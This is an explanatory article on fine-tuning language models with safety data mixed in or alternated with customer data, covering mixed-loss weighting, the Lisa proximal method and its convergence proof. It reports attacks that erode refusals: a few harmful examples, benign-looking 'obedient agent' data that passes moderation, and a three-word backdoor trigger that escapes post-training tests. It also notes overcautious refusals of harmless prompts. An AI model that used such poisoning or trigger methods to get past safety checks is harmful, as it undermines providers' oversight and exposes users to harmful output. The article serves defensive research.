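# Optimizing safety and task losses together when fine-tuning a language model: mixed batches, alternating updates and gradient projection

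## Why a provider trains on safety data and customer data together

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples to give it a particular style, format or skill. Several companies sell it as a service. According to OpenAI's guide *Supervised fine-tuning*, a customer writes example prompts with the answers it wants, uploads at least ten of them (OpenAI suggests starting with fifty), starts a training job on a chosen base model, and evaluates the result. OpenAI runs the training and hosts the new model, which the customer calls over the internet. A customer may want to fine-tune because a small, cheap model can be trained to do one narrow job well, or because the customer has private data that it would rather not include in every request (OpenAI, *Model optimization*).

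The customer supplies the fine-tuning data (the customer data), but the provider hosts the model and has to answer for its output. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on one of the schemes compared below, places the duty of keeping the model safe on the provider, which could face legal liability if the model produces harmful content. Providers train a model to refuse harmful requests before offering it for fine-tuning, but further training can undo this. One remedy is for the provider to add its own safety data to the customer's job, mostly harmful requests paired with refusals.

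### What a training job does to the weights

A language model has billions of numerical weights, written together as θ. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss measures how badly the model does on a set of examples, and training adjusts the weights to lower it. For text, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −log p is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1. In fine-tuning, the average typically includes only the tokens of the desired answer.

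The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per weight, each giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A gradient step moves all the weights a short distance the opposite way:

θ ← θ − η g

where g is the gradient on a small batch of examples and η, the learning rate, sets the length of the step. Write L_task and g_task for the loss on the customer data and its gradient, and L_safe and g_safe for the same quantities on the safety data. A small step on the customer data alone changes the safety loss by roughly −η (g_task · g_safe). So if the inner product of the two gradients is negative, learning the customer's task raises the safety loss. This is gradient conflict, and how often it occurs with ordinary customers is one of the disputed questions.

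Many fine-tuning jobs freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. For a weight matrix W, the trainer learns two thin matrices, B and A, and uses W + BA in place of W. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter holds 65,536. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* recommends LoRA to customers as faster and more affordable. Most of the research below also uses it, usually at rank 8.

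### The usual test, and what it shows

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, ran an experiment whose design recurs in much of the later work. They start with a file of training examples for a harmless task, commonly SST-2 (classifying film reviews as positive or negative), AG News (classifying news items by topic) or GSM8K (solving school mathematics problems in words). They then replace a fraction of the file, called the harmful ratio, with harmful questions and compliant answers from BeaverTails, a public dataset of question-and-answer pairs labelled for safety. The mixed file represents data from a customer who has slipped bad examples in among good ones. They assume that the provider cannot easily tell the two apart.

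After training, researchers measure task accuracy and the harmful score. Task accuracy is the model's accuracy on held-out examples of the harmless task. The harmful score is the share of unseen malicious prompts that the model answers harmfully, as judged by a classifier, so a lower score is safer. Some papers call this kind of measure the attack success rate.

With no defence at all, the results look like this (all figures are percentages):

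| Harmful ratio | Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues: harmful score | task accuracy | Gemma-3-4B, Yi and colleagues: harmful score | task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.6 | 95.30 | not reported | not reported |
| 5 | 49.1 | 95.30 | 34.9 | 94.38 |
| 10 | 51.6 | 94.95 | 51.0 | 94.15 |
| 20 | 52.5 | 95.76 | 54.1 | 94.38 |

In the Llama-2 experiment, making 5% of the customer's data harmful raised the harmful score by 14.5 points, which Huang and colleagues round up to "over 15%", while task accuracy stayed near 95. The harmful score of the same model without safety training rose from 24.1 to 54.9, with accuracy also near 95. A provider that measures only task accuracy will therefore miss the damage. It does show up in the safety loss, which had been trained almost to zero before the customer's data arrived and afterwards rose with the share of harmful examples.

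The two papers' harmful scores show the same pattern, but they aren't directly comparable because the models and judges differ. The Llama-2 model was a base model that the researchers had safety-trained themselves, whereas Gemma-3-4B-IT is a finished chat model. The Llama-2 model failed a third of the prompts from the start, and even a run that spent every step on safety data ended with a harmful score of 34.0. Huang and colleagues used the BeaverTails moderation model as the judge, while Yi and colleagues used Llama-Guard-3-8B on 1,000 prompts.

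The design also favours defences because Yi and colleagues draw the harmful examples, the safety data and the test prompts all from BeaverTails or an enriched version of it, so the provider's refusals closely resemble both the attack data and the test prompts. SST-2 is also an easy task with a one-word answer, and most methods get about 94% or 95% right, which leaves little room for a loss of capability to show. GSM8K is a better test for such a loss. Most of the published tests use open models of roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters and were run by people proposing their own defence.

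### Harmless data can erode refusals too

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) brought attention to the problem with *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. To test the models, they wrote 330 harmful requests covering eleven categories of prohibited use, had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and reported the share rated 5. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of under $0.20, raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, ten examples raised it from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to 80.3%.

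More surprisingly, fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the rate of harmful responses. A single pass over Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally increased it further. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model may forget its safety training as its weights change, or that being helpful may conflict with refusing.

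These results are from 2023 models, but the basic effect has held up on newer ones. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three later chat models separately on mathematics problems and on database queries, with no harmful examples in either dataset. After five passes over the data, the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 1.5% to 7.6% with the mathematics and to 28.5% with the queries. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it rose from 12.1% to 14.5% and 27.0%, and for Mistral-7B-Instruct from 23.6% to 29.4% and 34.5%. The rate rose in all six cases, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the data. On clean SST-2 data, Huang and colleagues saw almost no change (34.6, against 34.0 after safety training alone). Harmless fine-tuning often seems to weaken refusals, but neither the effect nor its size should be assumed.

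### What providers say they do

A provider can screen a customer's data before training and test the finished model afterward. Microsoft does both. Its *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, describes scanning the customer's file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and failing the job if the scan finds too much. After training, Microsoft runs simulated conversations with the new model and withholds deployment if the rate of harmful answers exceeds a set limit. OpenAI also tests the finished model. According to its *Supervised fine-tuning*, it sets a separate pass threshold for each category of harm and blocks a model that fails too many examples in any of them. Neither company's published procedure includes adding safety data to a customer's job, though either could do so without announcing it.

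OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning. According to its *Deprecations* page, new customers lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Microsoft was still adding features to its own service in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026), and the software company Tessl reports that Google's Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon Bedrock still offer managed fine-tuning.

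Screening and testing both miss problems. When Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool, it flagged 17 of the requests and 21 of the answers. They also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, in which the model took on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carried out innocent instructions. None of the screening tools they tried flagged these examples, yet fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. A better filter helps, but the BeaverTails moderation model that Huang and colleagues used still misses 7.71% of harmful items. In a file of 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, it would let about 39 through.

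Testing after fine-tuning can also miss harmful behavior that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples whose requests ended in three "magic words", together with 100 ordinary harmful requests followed by refusals. On plain prompts the model looked nearly as safe as the original, with 4.2% of its responses harmful. With the three words added, 63.3% were harmful. The refusals kept the harmful rate low on plain prompts but did not remove the trigger, so a low harmful score on plain prompts for any scheme below does not rule one out.

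These checks are also insufficient in a more ordinary case, when harmless data weakens a model's refusals. If a model fails the final safety evaluation, Microsoft advises the customer to review the training data and resubmit the job, but a customer who uploaded only harmless database queries has nothing to remove. That customer needs a training method that teaches the model the queries while preserving its refusals, which neither filtering the data nor testing the finished model provides.

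Qi and colleagues suggested that providers mix safety data into every fine-tuning job. In their test, adding 100 safety examples to 100 harmful ones cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, which is still far above the original model's 1.8%.

### Two losses and one set of weights

The provider now wants one set of weights that does well on both datasets:

minimize over θ: L_task(θ) and L_safe(θ)

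When there are two quantities to minimize, there may be no single best model. Suppose that model A has a harmful score of 10 and an accuracy of 94, B has 14 and 95, and C has 14 and 93. A is better than C on both measures, so nobody should choose C. The choice between A and B depends on how much a point of accuracy is worth. The trade-off frontier (or Pareto frontier) is the set of models like A and B, for which no available model is better on one measure without being worse on the other. A training scheme can fall short by producing a model off the frontier, like C, or one on a part of the frontier that the provider did not want. If the two aims hardly conflict, the frontier shrinks towards a single point, and most sensible schemes should produce a model close to it.

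There is a wrinkle in this formulation. When a fraction p of the customer's file is harmful, the loss that the provider minimizes is really a blend:

L_task = (1 − p) L_benign + p L_harmful

Minimizing L_harmful means learning to comply with harmful requests, which L_safe penalizes. Only an attacker wants L_harmful to go down. A good scheme should therefore not fully minimize L_task, so the test measures accuracy on the harmless task alone. But the provider sees the harmless and harmful data only mixed together.

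Researchers have proposed four main ways of handling the two losses:

- Mixed batches: pool the safety examples with the customer's and take ordinary gradient steps on one combined loss, L_task + λ L_safe, where the safety weight λ sets how much the safety data count.
- Alternating optimization: train for some steps on the safety data, then for some on the customer data, and repeat, with a penalty on how far the weights drift between one switch and the next.
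- Gradient projection: when the customer's gradient would raise the safety loss, subtract the part of it that does so and step along what remains.
- A fixed limit: minimize the customer's loss alone, on condition that the safety loss stays below a ceiling set in advance.

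## One weighted loss over mixed batches

The simplest way to train on both datasets is to add the two losses and minimize the sum:

minimize over θ: L_task(θ) + λ L_safe(θ)

The safety weight λ sets how much the task loss can rise in exchange for a lower safety loss. At λ = 2, a model that cuts the safety loss by 0.1 lowers the total loss as long as its task loss rises by less than 0.2. The gradient of the sum is g_task + λ g_safe, so any existing optimizer can be used unchanged. The provider needs one extra dataset and has one number to tune. Some papers write α L_safe + (1 − α) L_task instead, which has the same minimizer when λ = α/(1 − α). An α of 0.5 corresponds to a λ of 1, and an α of 0.1 to a λ of about 0.11.

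### Why it might be enough

Suppose a model has the lowest possible weighted sum for some positive λ. Any model that was better on one loss and no worse on the other would have a lower sum, so no such model exists. The original model is therefore on the trade-off frontier, and changing λ moves it along the frontier. Real training only gets close to the lowest sum, and a frontier in losses isn't quite a frontier in harmful scores and accuracy, but this is still a good reason to try the weighted sum before more elaborate methods.

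The scheme also corrects itself to some extent. One small step on the mixed loss changes the safety loss by roughly

−η (g_task · g_safe + λ ‖g_safe‖²)

where ‖g_safe‖² is the squared length of the safety gradient. The second term always pushes the safety loss down. Even when the two gradients conflict, the step lowers the safety loss as long as λ is larger than −(g_task · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖². If the inner product is −0.5 and the squared length is 2, for example, any λ above 0.25 will do. A model that already refuses harmful requests starts with a safety loss near zero and usually a small g_safe, so the extra term hardly disturbs the customer's task. If the customer's data starts to wear down the refusals, the safety loss rises, g_safe tends to grow, and the pull back towards refusing gets stronger with no change in λ. The threshold does move from step to step, and researchers dispute whether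 a weight that followed it would do the same work as gradient projection.

A provider can add its safety data without editing the loss, by appending it to the customer's file and shuffling. Qi and colleagues suggested this for fine-tuning services and pointed out that open-source developers could build trainers that do it by default. Other defences keep the same summed loss and change only the safety examples. According to Zhang, Ma and colleagues, one such defence, BackdoorAlign, puts a secret trigger into the safety examples, and adding the trigger to users' prompts after training activates the refusals.

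### Pooling the data sets the weight

A provider that pools the two datasets has chosen a λ, whether or not it meant to. Say the pool holds N_task customer examples and N_safe safety examples. If the trainer averages the loss within each example and then across examples, it minimizes

(N_task L_task + N_safe L_safe) / (N_task + N_safe)

which has the same minimum as L_task + λ L_safe with λ = N_safe / N_task. Adding 500 safety examples to 20,000 customer examples therefore gives a λ of 0.025.

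Cross-entropy is more often an average over all the answer tokens in a batch, and then λ is the ratio of token counts. This matters because refusals are short. In a batch with 2 safety examples of 20 tokens each and 62 customer examples of 200 tokens each, averaging per example gives the safety data 2/64 of the weight, or 3.1%, while averaging per token gives it 40/12,440, or 0.3%. If the customer's answers were one-token labels, as in classifying film reviews, the same two refusals would make up 40 of the 102 tokens and have 39% of the weight.

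Splitting a batch to save memory can make the refusals' weight depend on chance. Suppose the trainer processes the batch of 64 as 32 pairs, averages the loss over the tokens in each pair, and then averages across pairs. The two refusals together get 3.1% of the weight if they land in the same pair and about 0.6% if they land in different pairs.

The trainer can easily fix this by averaging the safety and task losses separately and multiplying the safety loss by an explicit weight λ. The meaning of λ then doesn't depend on how long the customer's answers are, but the provider still has to choose its value.

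### The founding experiments

Later papers use the experiment in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) as the standard version of mixing, under the names SafeInstr and SafeTune. The researchers drew 2,000 questions at random from Anthropic's red-teaming dataset, in which hired workers had tried to provoke a model into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe reply, usually a refusal. The researchers then added between 100 and 2,000 of these pairs to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca and trained LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B on the mixture with LoRA for four passes.

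They checked 50 answers to malicious instructions from the model with no added safety data and judged 44 unsafe. They also measured harmfulness with a purpose-trained classifier and OpenAI's moderation tool. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce it substantially. By example count, that is a λ of 0.025 to 0.05. Capability barely fell: with 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA-7B scored 77.09 on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and 79.33 on PIQA (physical common sense), compared with 77.16 and 79.65 with none.

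With 2,000 safety examples, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The models also complied with harmful instructions more often when Bianchi and colleagues trained them on the original questions ("How do I break into a house?") instead of the rewritten instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). The starting models had no safety training to lose, and Alpaca is not a malicious dataset. The experiment shows that a few hundred examples can teach refusals alongside a harmless task, which is easier than protecting existing refusals from an attacker.

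In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) came closer to the provider's problem. They studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Developers often build these by fine-tuning a safety-trained language model on image tasks, which makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. Removing the training examples that a classifier flagged as harmful only partly restored the refusals. Zong and colleagues therefore built VLGuard, a set of about 3,000 question-and-answer pairs on 2,000 images, and retrained several models with VLGuard added to the training data. It made up 0.3% of that data for the LLaVA-v1.5 models and 0.1% for the MiniGPT-v2 models. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the models answered instead of refusing. Zong and colleagues measured this mostly by looking for stock refusal phrases.

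| Test | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | with VLGuard | MiniGPT-v2 | with VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request about a harmless image | 87.46 | 0.90 | 88.17 | 6.27 |
| Harmful image | 72.62 | 0.90 | 87.33 | 10.18 |
| Harmful request written out inside an image | 90.40 | 0.00 | 93.60 | 0.00 |
| Harmful text request, with an order to begin "Absolutely, here's" | 78.27 | 10.58 | 22.50 | 5.10 |
| Harmless text request that looks harmful (higher is better) | 91.20 | 82.40 | 88.80 | 84.00 |

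These are large gains for so little data, and helpfulness on ordinary image questions rose slightly in both models. But LLaVA still complied with about one in ten text requests that specified how the answer should begin, and MiniGPT-v2 still answered questions for one in ten harmful images. Both models also refused more harmless requests than before.

In a related test, Zong and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained LLaVA model on safety data plus 5,000 ordinary examples. When the safety data was the text-only set from Bianchi and colleagues, the model refused every plain harmful text request but still answered 85.13% of the harmful requests about harmless images. When they removed all the privacy examples from VLGuard, however, the model still learned to refuse harmful images that involved privacy. In both papers, refusals spread easily to new topics (or at least to this one) but poorly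 to new formats, which is a problem for a provider whose customers invent their own formats.

Qi and colleagues tested the harder case, in which an attacker fine-tunes the model. They added safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues to three of the files they had used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the harmfulness rate in percent, with the number of added safety examples in brackets.

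| Customer data | Original model | No safety data | Smallest addition | Middle addition | Largest addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 | 91.8 | 72.1 (10) | 26.4 (50) | 23.0 (100) |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples | 0 | 87.3 | 43.3 (3) | 40.0 (5) | 13.0 (10) |
| Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 | 21.8 (250) | 19.7 (500) | 22.1 (1,000) |

Safety data helped in every case but never restored the model to its original level of safety, and adding more brought diminishing returns. On the harmful file, going from 50 to 100 safety examples gained only 3.4 points. On Alpaca, going from 250 to 1,000 gained nothing. Qi and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the training method, since OpenAI had aligned the original model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and imitating a set of refusals may not reach the same level. Given the Alpaca results, we shouldn't assume that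 a bigger λ will always close the gap.

### One weight does not suit every job

The main difficulty with this scheme is that a λ suited to one customer can be a poor choice for another. In a January 2026 paper, Zhang, Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a range of weights on four tasks: mathematics problems, database queries, dialogue summaries and toxic message detection. For each task, they found the interval of weights where the model still learned the task well and safety losses stayed under control. The interval was fairly wide for database queries and narrow for mathematics, and some of the intervals barely overlapped. A provider with one fixed λ would therefore serve some customers badly.

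The formula in the paper attaches α to the safety loss, but the text describes a larger α as better for the task and worse for safety, the opposite of what the formula implies. The edges of each interval also depend on what the researchers judged to be a significant gain and a controlled loss. So the sweep supports the claim that good weights differ by task, but it doesn't give values of λ that others could copy. The results call for some further caution because Zhang, Ma and colleagues were arguing for their own projection method.

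A provider can't determine the right λ from the damage that fine-tuning does without safety data. Without that data, the database queries damaged this model far more than the mathematics did, yet it was easier to find a suitable λ for the queries.

In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a second source of trouble in the safety data itself. They fine-tuned three chat models on seven harmless tasks, adding one safety example for every hundred customer examples. They drew the safety examples from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis, first at random and then with their own selection method. The table shows the attack success rate (in percent), averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful prompts.

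| Model | No safety data | BeaverTails, random | BeaverTails, selected | Aegis, random | Aegis, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 20.24 | 59.23 | 13.70 | 7.50 | 4.31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 19.06 | 50.08 | 12.29 | 13.77 | 4.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 78.75 | 88.31 | 62.43 | 37.77 | 29.96 |

Random examples from Aegis helped all three models, but random examples from BeaverTails made all three less safe than training with no safety data. On mathematics problems, adding more BeaverTails examples made things worse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to noise. BeaverTails contains harmful answers as well as safe ones, so a random sample partly trains the model to comply with harmful requests. In one pair they print, someone asks how to slip an insect into another person's food and gets a compliant answer.

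Noise is probably not the whole explanation. A competing selection method in the same comparison used a classifier to keep only refusals of harmful requests, then balanced them across types of harm. With BeaverTails, it left Llama3 at 27.89%, worse than training without safety data. The classifier may have missed some bad pairs, but another experiment suggests a different cause. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues split harmful prompts from Aegis into those the model already refused and those it answered, and paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. Training on the prompts the model had answered led to lower attack success rates in all three models than training on those it had refused.

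Their selection method builds on this result. It averages the model's internal activations over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers, then scores any response by how much closer its activations are to the refusal average than to the harmful one. It keeps the candidate safety examples with the largest gap between the score of the reference answer and the score of the model's own answer to the same prompt. This calculation depends on the provider's base model and not on the customer's file, so a provider could do it once and use the chosen examples in every job. Fixing bad safety data therefore takes much less work than dealing with a λ that varies by customer.

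The *DataRx* results may also help explain why λ varies. With random Aegis examples, Llama3's attack success rate fell from 16.47% to 1.75% on WinoGrande, a multiple-choice test, but only from 28.48% to 21.75% on writing code and from 13.96% to 12.03% on translating documents. Mistral's rate also fell sharply on WinoGrande and barely changed on code or translation. Multiple-choice answers are very short, while programs and translations are long, so per-token averaging would give the same 1% of safety examples much more weight on WinoGrande. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it doesn't fit Qwen2.5's result on code, where the rate fell from 20.67% to 3.19%. If it is even partly right, some of the variation in λ comes from counting examples instead of tokens, and an explicit weight on separately averaged losses would remove that part.

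### Tuning the weight for each job

The provider can tune λ for each customer by training several copies of the model with different values of λ, testing each one, and delivering the best. The tests need to cover harmful prompts, the customer's own task, and harmless prompts that look harmful, because too much safety data often makes a model refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues and Zong and colleagues both observed this, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that lower attack success rates generally came with more of these refusals.

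The compute required depends mainly on how many copies of the model are trained. Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that five passes over a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful examples took 1.26 GPU-hours on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 1.66 with 1,000 safety examples mixed in. At that rate, trying five weights would take 8.3 GPU-hours, or about 6.6 times the plain job, before any testing. This is trivial for one small job on a small model, but it multiplies the whole training bill for a service that runs many jobs on larger models. Huang and colleagues had already objected that even a single mixed run adds compute to every fine-tuning request, whereas a defence built into the model before customers arrive requires compute only once.

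A provider can avoid most of this by training each job once at a default λ, running the safety test that companies such as Microsoft already apply to finished models, and training again with a larger λ only if the model fails. If one job in five needed a second run and none needed a third, the average would be 1.2 runs per job. Shorter trial runs on part of the customer's data would also use less compute, but safety tends to decline as training goes on, so a weight that looks safe in a short trial may be too small for the full job.

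Tuning λ also requires a reliable measure of task performance, which the provider may not have. If some of the customer's examples are harmful, a held-out part of the same file will contain harmful examples too, and a model will score better on it by complying with them. Choosing the λ with the best held-out score would then favour the λ that gives the least protection. A safer method is to choose the smallest λ that passes the safety test without making the model refuse harmless requests.

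## Alternating between the two datasets with a penalty on drift

A provider can alternate between the two datasets rather than mix them. Each step then averages the loss over examples of one kind, so long customer answers can't outweigh short refusals within a batch. The provider chooses how many steps each dataset gets instead of setting λ directly.

Huang and colleagues call this bi-state optimization. Their aim is to minimize L_safe + L_task, the weighted sum with λ = 1, and they do it in cycles:

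1. Take K₁ gradient steps on batches of safety data.
2. Starting from the resulting weights, take K₂ gradient steps on batches of customer data.
3. Go back to step 1, until training has run for T cycles.

The customer gets the weights from the end of the last block of customer steps. Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 1,000 steps per cycle and five examples per batch. For safety data they reused the 10,000 BeaverTails examples that had taught the model to refuse. The customer's file was based on SST-2 and had 5,000 examples, 10% of them harmful.

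### What happens when the safety data gets few steps

With 500 steps on each dataset, the harmful score was 46.0, compared with 51.6 when every step went to the customer data. But safety steps use compute without teaching the customer's task, so a provider would want as few as possible. The harmful score was 37.3 with 900 safety steps and 100 customer steps per cycle, and 48.4 with 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps. Using only 100 safety steps therefore recovered just 3.2 of the 17.6 points between training on customer data alone and training on safety data alone (34.0).

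To find out why, Huang and colleagues tracked three quantities during training. The safety loss climbed steeply when the safety data got few steps. The length of g_safe + g_task, which is zero at a minimum of the summed loss, stayed near zero only in the 900/100 run. That run also had the least weight drift between switches. They conjecture that excess drift causes the problem, because the weights move to fit only the customer data during a long block of customer steps, and a short block of safety steps can't bring them back.

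### Lisa's penalty

Their remedy, Lisa (short for "lazy safety alignment"), adds a proximal term to each block. This is a penalty on the squared distance from the weights at the last switch. Let v be the weights at the end of the previous customer block and u the weights at the end of the safety block. One cycle of Lisa is then

u = the θ that minimizes L_safe(θ) + (μ/2) ‖θ − v‖²

v = the θ that minimizes L_task(θ) + (μ/2) ‖θ − u‖²

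where the second line overwrites v. The proximal strength μ, which the Lisa paper writes as ρ, sets how expensive it is to move. In practice the trainer approximates each minimization with K₁ or K₂ gradient steps. A step in the safety block becomes

θ ← θ − η [g_safe + μ(θ − v)]

and a step in the customer block has the same form, with g_task and u. Right after a switch, θ equals the reference weights, so the penalty has no effect. As the block goes on and the weights move away, the pull back grows in proportion to the distance. The trainer needs only one extra copy of the trained weights, which with LoRA means one extra copy of the adapter. By default, Lisa uses μ = 1 and splits each cycle into 100 safety steps and 900 customer steps.

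A value of μ that works in one job may not work in another. Huang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimizer that moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. At their learning rate of 0.00001, a weight can move only about 0.009 in 900 steps, so with μ = 1 the penalty adds at most about 0.009 to that weight's gradient. The penalty matters for weights whose loss gradient is about that small or smaller, so its effect depends on the model, the learning rate and the length of the block.

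### An example with one weight

Take a model with a single weight w, and let

L_safe = w²/2 and L_task = (w − 1)²/2

The safety loss is lowest at w = 0 and the task loss at w = 1. Their sum is lowest at w = 0.5, where each loss is 0.125.

If the trainer alternates with no penalty and solves each problem completely, the safety block takes w to 0, the customer block takes it to 1, and the next cycle does the same. Training ends at 1, where it would have ended with no safety data.

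With the penalty, the safety block moves the weight from v to u = μv/(1 + μ), and the customer block moves it from u to (1 + μu)/(1 + μ). After enough cycles the two endpoints stop changing, at

u = μ/(1 + 2μ) and v = (1 + μ)/(1 + 2μ)

| μ | w after safety block | w after customer block | Summed loss after customer block | Factor by which the distance to the settled cycle shrinks, per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
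| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0 (settles at once) |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.278 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.474 | 0.526 | 0.251 | 0.81 |

A larger μ brings both endpoints closer to 0.5, but the weights take longer to reach them. A model that has just had safety training starts at w = 0. With μ = 1, the first three cycles end at 0.5, 0.625 and 0.656, and with μ = 9 they end at 0.1, 0.181 and 0.247. Covering 99% of the distance to the final value takes 4 cycles with μ = 1 and 22 with μ = 9. The training curves for Lisa run to 20,000 steps, or 20 cycles. A language model's loss isn't a simple quadratic, so these numbers don't carry over, but they show how a job with a large μ can end with the weights still close to their safe starting point.

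Short blocks can limit drift as the penalty does. Suppose we drop the penalty and take one gradient step on each loss in turn, with a learning rate of 0.1. The safety step takes w to 0.9w and the customer step takes w to 0.9w + 0.1. These are exactly the updates that μ = 9 gives when each block is solved completely, so w again settles into a cycle between 0.474 and 0.526. This suggests that a provider could control drift without a penalty by switching datasets more often.

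### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Huang and colleagues prove that Lisa converges if μ is greater than L, the smoothness constant of the two losses. If the weights move a distance d, neither loss's gradient changes by more than L × d. In the example above, L = 1.

The proof is short enough to follow. Because u exactly minimizes its penalized loss, the gradient of that loss at u is zero, so

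g_safe(u) = −μ(u − v_old)

where v_old is the value of v from the previous cycle. In the same way, g_task(v) = −μ(v − u). Adding the two equations gives

g_safe(u) + g_task(v) = −μ(v − v_old)

When μ > L, each cycle lowers L_safe(u) + L_task(v) + (μ/2)‖u − v‖² by at least (μ − L)/2 times the sum of the squared distances that u and v moved. Because the losses are bounded below, these moves must shrink to zero. The right-hand side of the last equation then also shrinks to zero, so the two gradients cancel in the limit.

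The theorem assumes that the losses are smooth and bounded below, and that some subsequence of the weights converges, which is guaranteed if the weights stay bounded. The result on convergence speed also assumes the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, a condition on how steep the combined quantity is near its flat points. Depending on this steepness, Lisa converges in finitely many cycles, at a geometric rate, or more slowly.

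Most of these assumptions are standard in optimization theory, but the proof assumes that each block solves its problem exactly, which clearly doesn't happen in real training. In Lisa's default setting, a safety block takes 100 steps on batches of five, so it uses 500 of the 10,000 safety examples, once each. Smoothness is also doubtful for a deep network. For instance, a LoRA adapter multiplies two trained matrices, so its gradients can change faster as the matrices grow. And since nobody knows L for a given model and customer, a provider can't use the theorem to choose μ.

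The bigger problem is that the gradients that cancel in the theorem are measured at different points, g_safe at u and g_task at v. Huang and colleagues describe the limit as a stationary point of the summed loss, which is true only if u and v coincide. The equations above show that the distance between them is ‖g_task(v)‖/μ, so they coincide only when the customer's gradient is zero at v, in which case the safety gradient is zero there too. Otherwise a larger μ narrows the gap without closing it. In the example with no penalty, alternation ends up swinging between 0 and 1, the worst outcome in the table. The theorem's measure of success can't distinguish this outcome from a good one, because g_safe(0) and g_task(1) are both zero and so is their sum.

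The Lisa paper also says that a large enough μ is necessary for convergence, but the theorem only shows that it is sufficient. In the one-weight example, the method converges for any positive μ, including values far below L.

### How much the penalty helped

The experiments make a better case for the penalty than the theorem does. Huang and colleagues varied μ with the split fixed at 100/900 and 10% of the customer's data harmful:

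| μ | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 49.0 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 41.7 | 40.9 | 37.1 | 36.3 |
| Task accuracy (SST-2) | 95.41 | 95.87 | 96.33 | 95.87 | 95.07 | 94.61 | 94.50 |

Raising the penalty μ from 0 to 10 cut the harmful score by 12.7 points, to within about two points of the score from training on safety data alone. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points, or about eight of the 872 test reviews. Most of the benefit came between μ = 0.1 and μ = 5. Differences of a point or less probably mean little, since Lisa's default setting scores 40.2 in one of the paper's tables and 40.9 in others.

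It would be a mistake to conclude that a large μ is nearly free. As μ grows without limit, the weights can't leave their starting point and the model never learns the task. SST-2 is easy enough that even μ = 10 didn't get close to that point, and the sweep covers no harder task. The other experiment on Lisa's settings does include one, GSM8K's mathematics problems. It keeps μ at 1 and changes the split of steps:

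| Safety / customer steps | Bi-state, SST-2: harmful score | Lisa, SST-2: harmful score | accuracy | Lisa, GSM8K: harmful score | accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000/0 | 34.0 | 33.8 | 3.56 | 33.8 | 4.3 |
| 900/100 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 94.61 | 35.5 | 18.7 |
| 700/300 | 42.2 | 37.1 | 94.50 | 35.3 | 18.2 |
| 500/500 | 46.0 | 37.9 | 94.38 | 35.4 | 17.3 |
| 300/700 | 46.4 | 39.6 | 94.72 | 35.5 | 15.3 |
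| 100/900 | 48.4 | 40.9 | 95.07 | 34.9 | 14.3 |
| 0/1000 | 51.6 | 32.0 | 86.01 | 34.0 | 4.2 |

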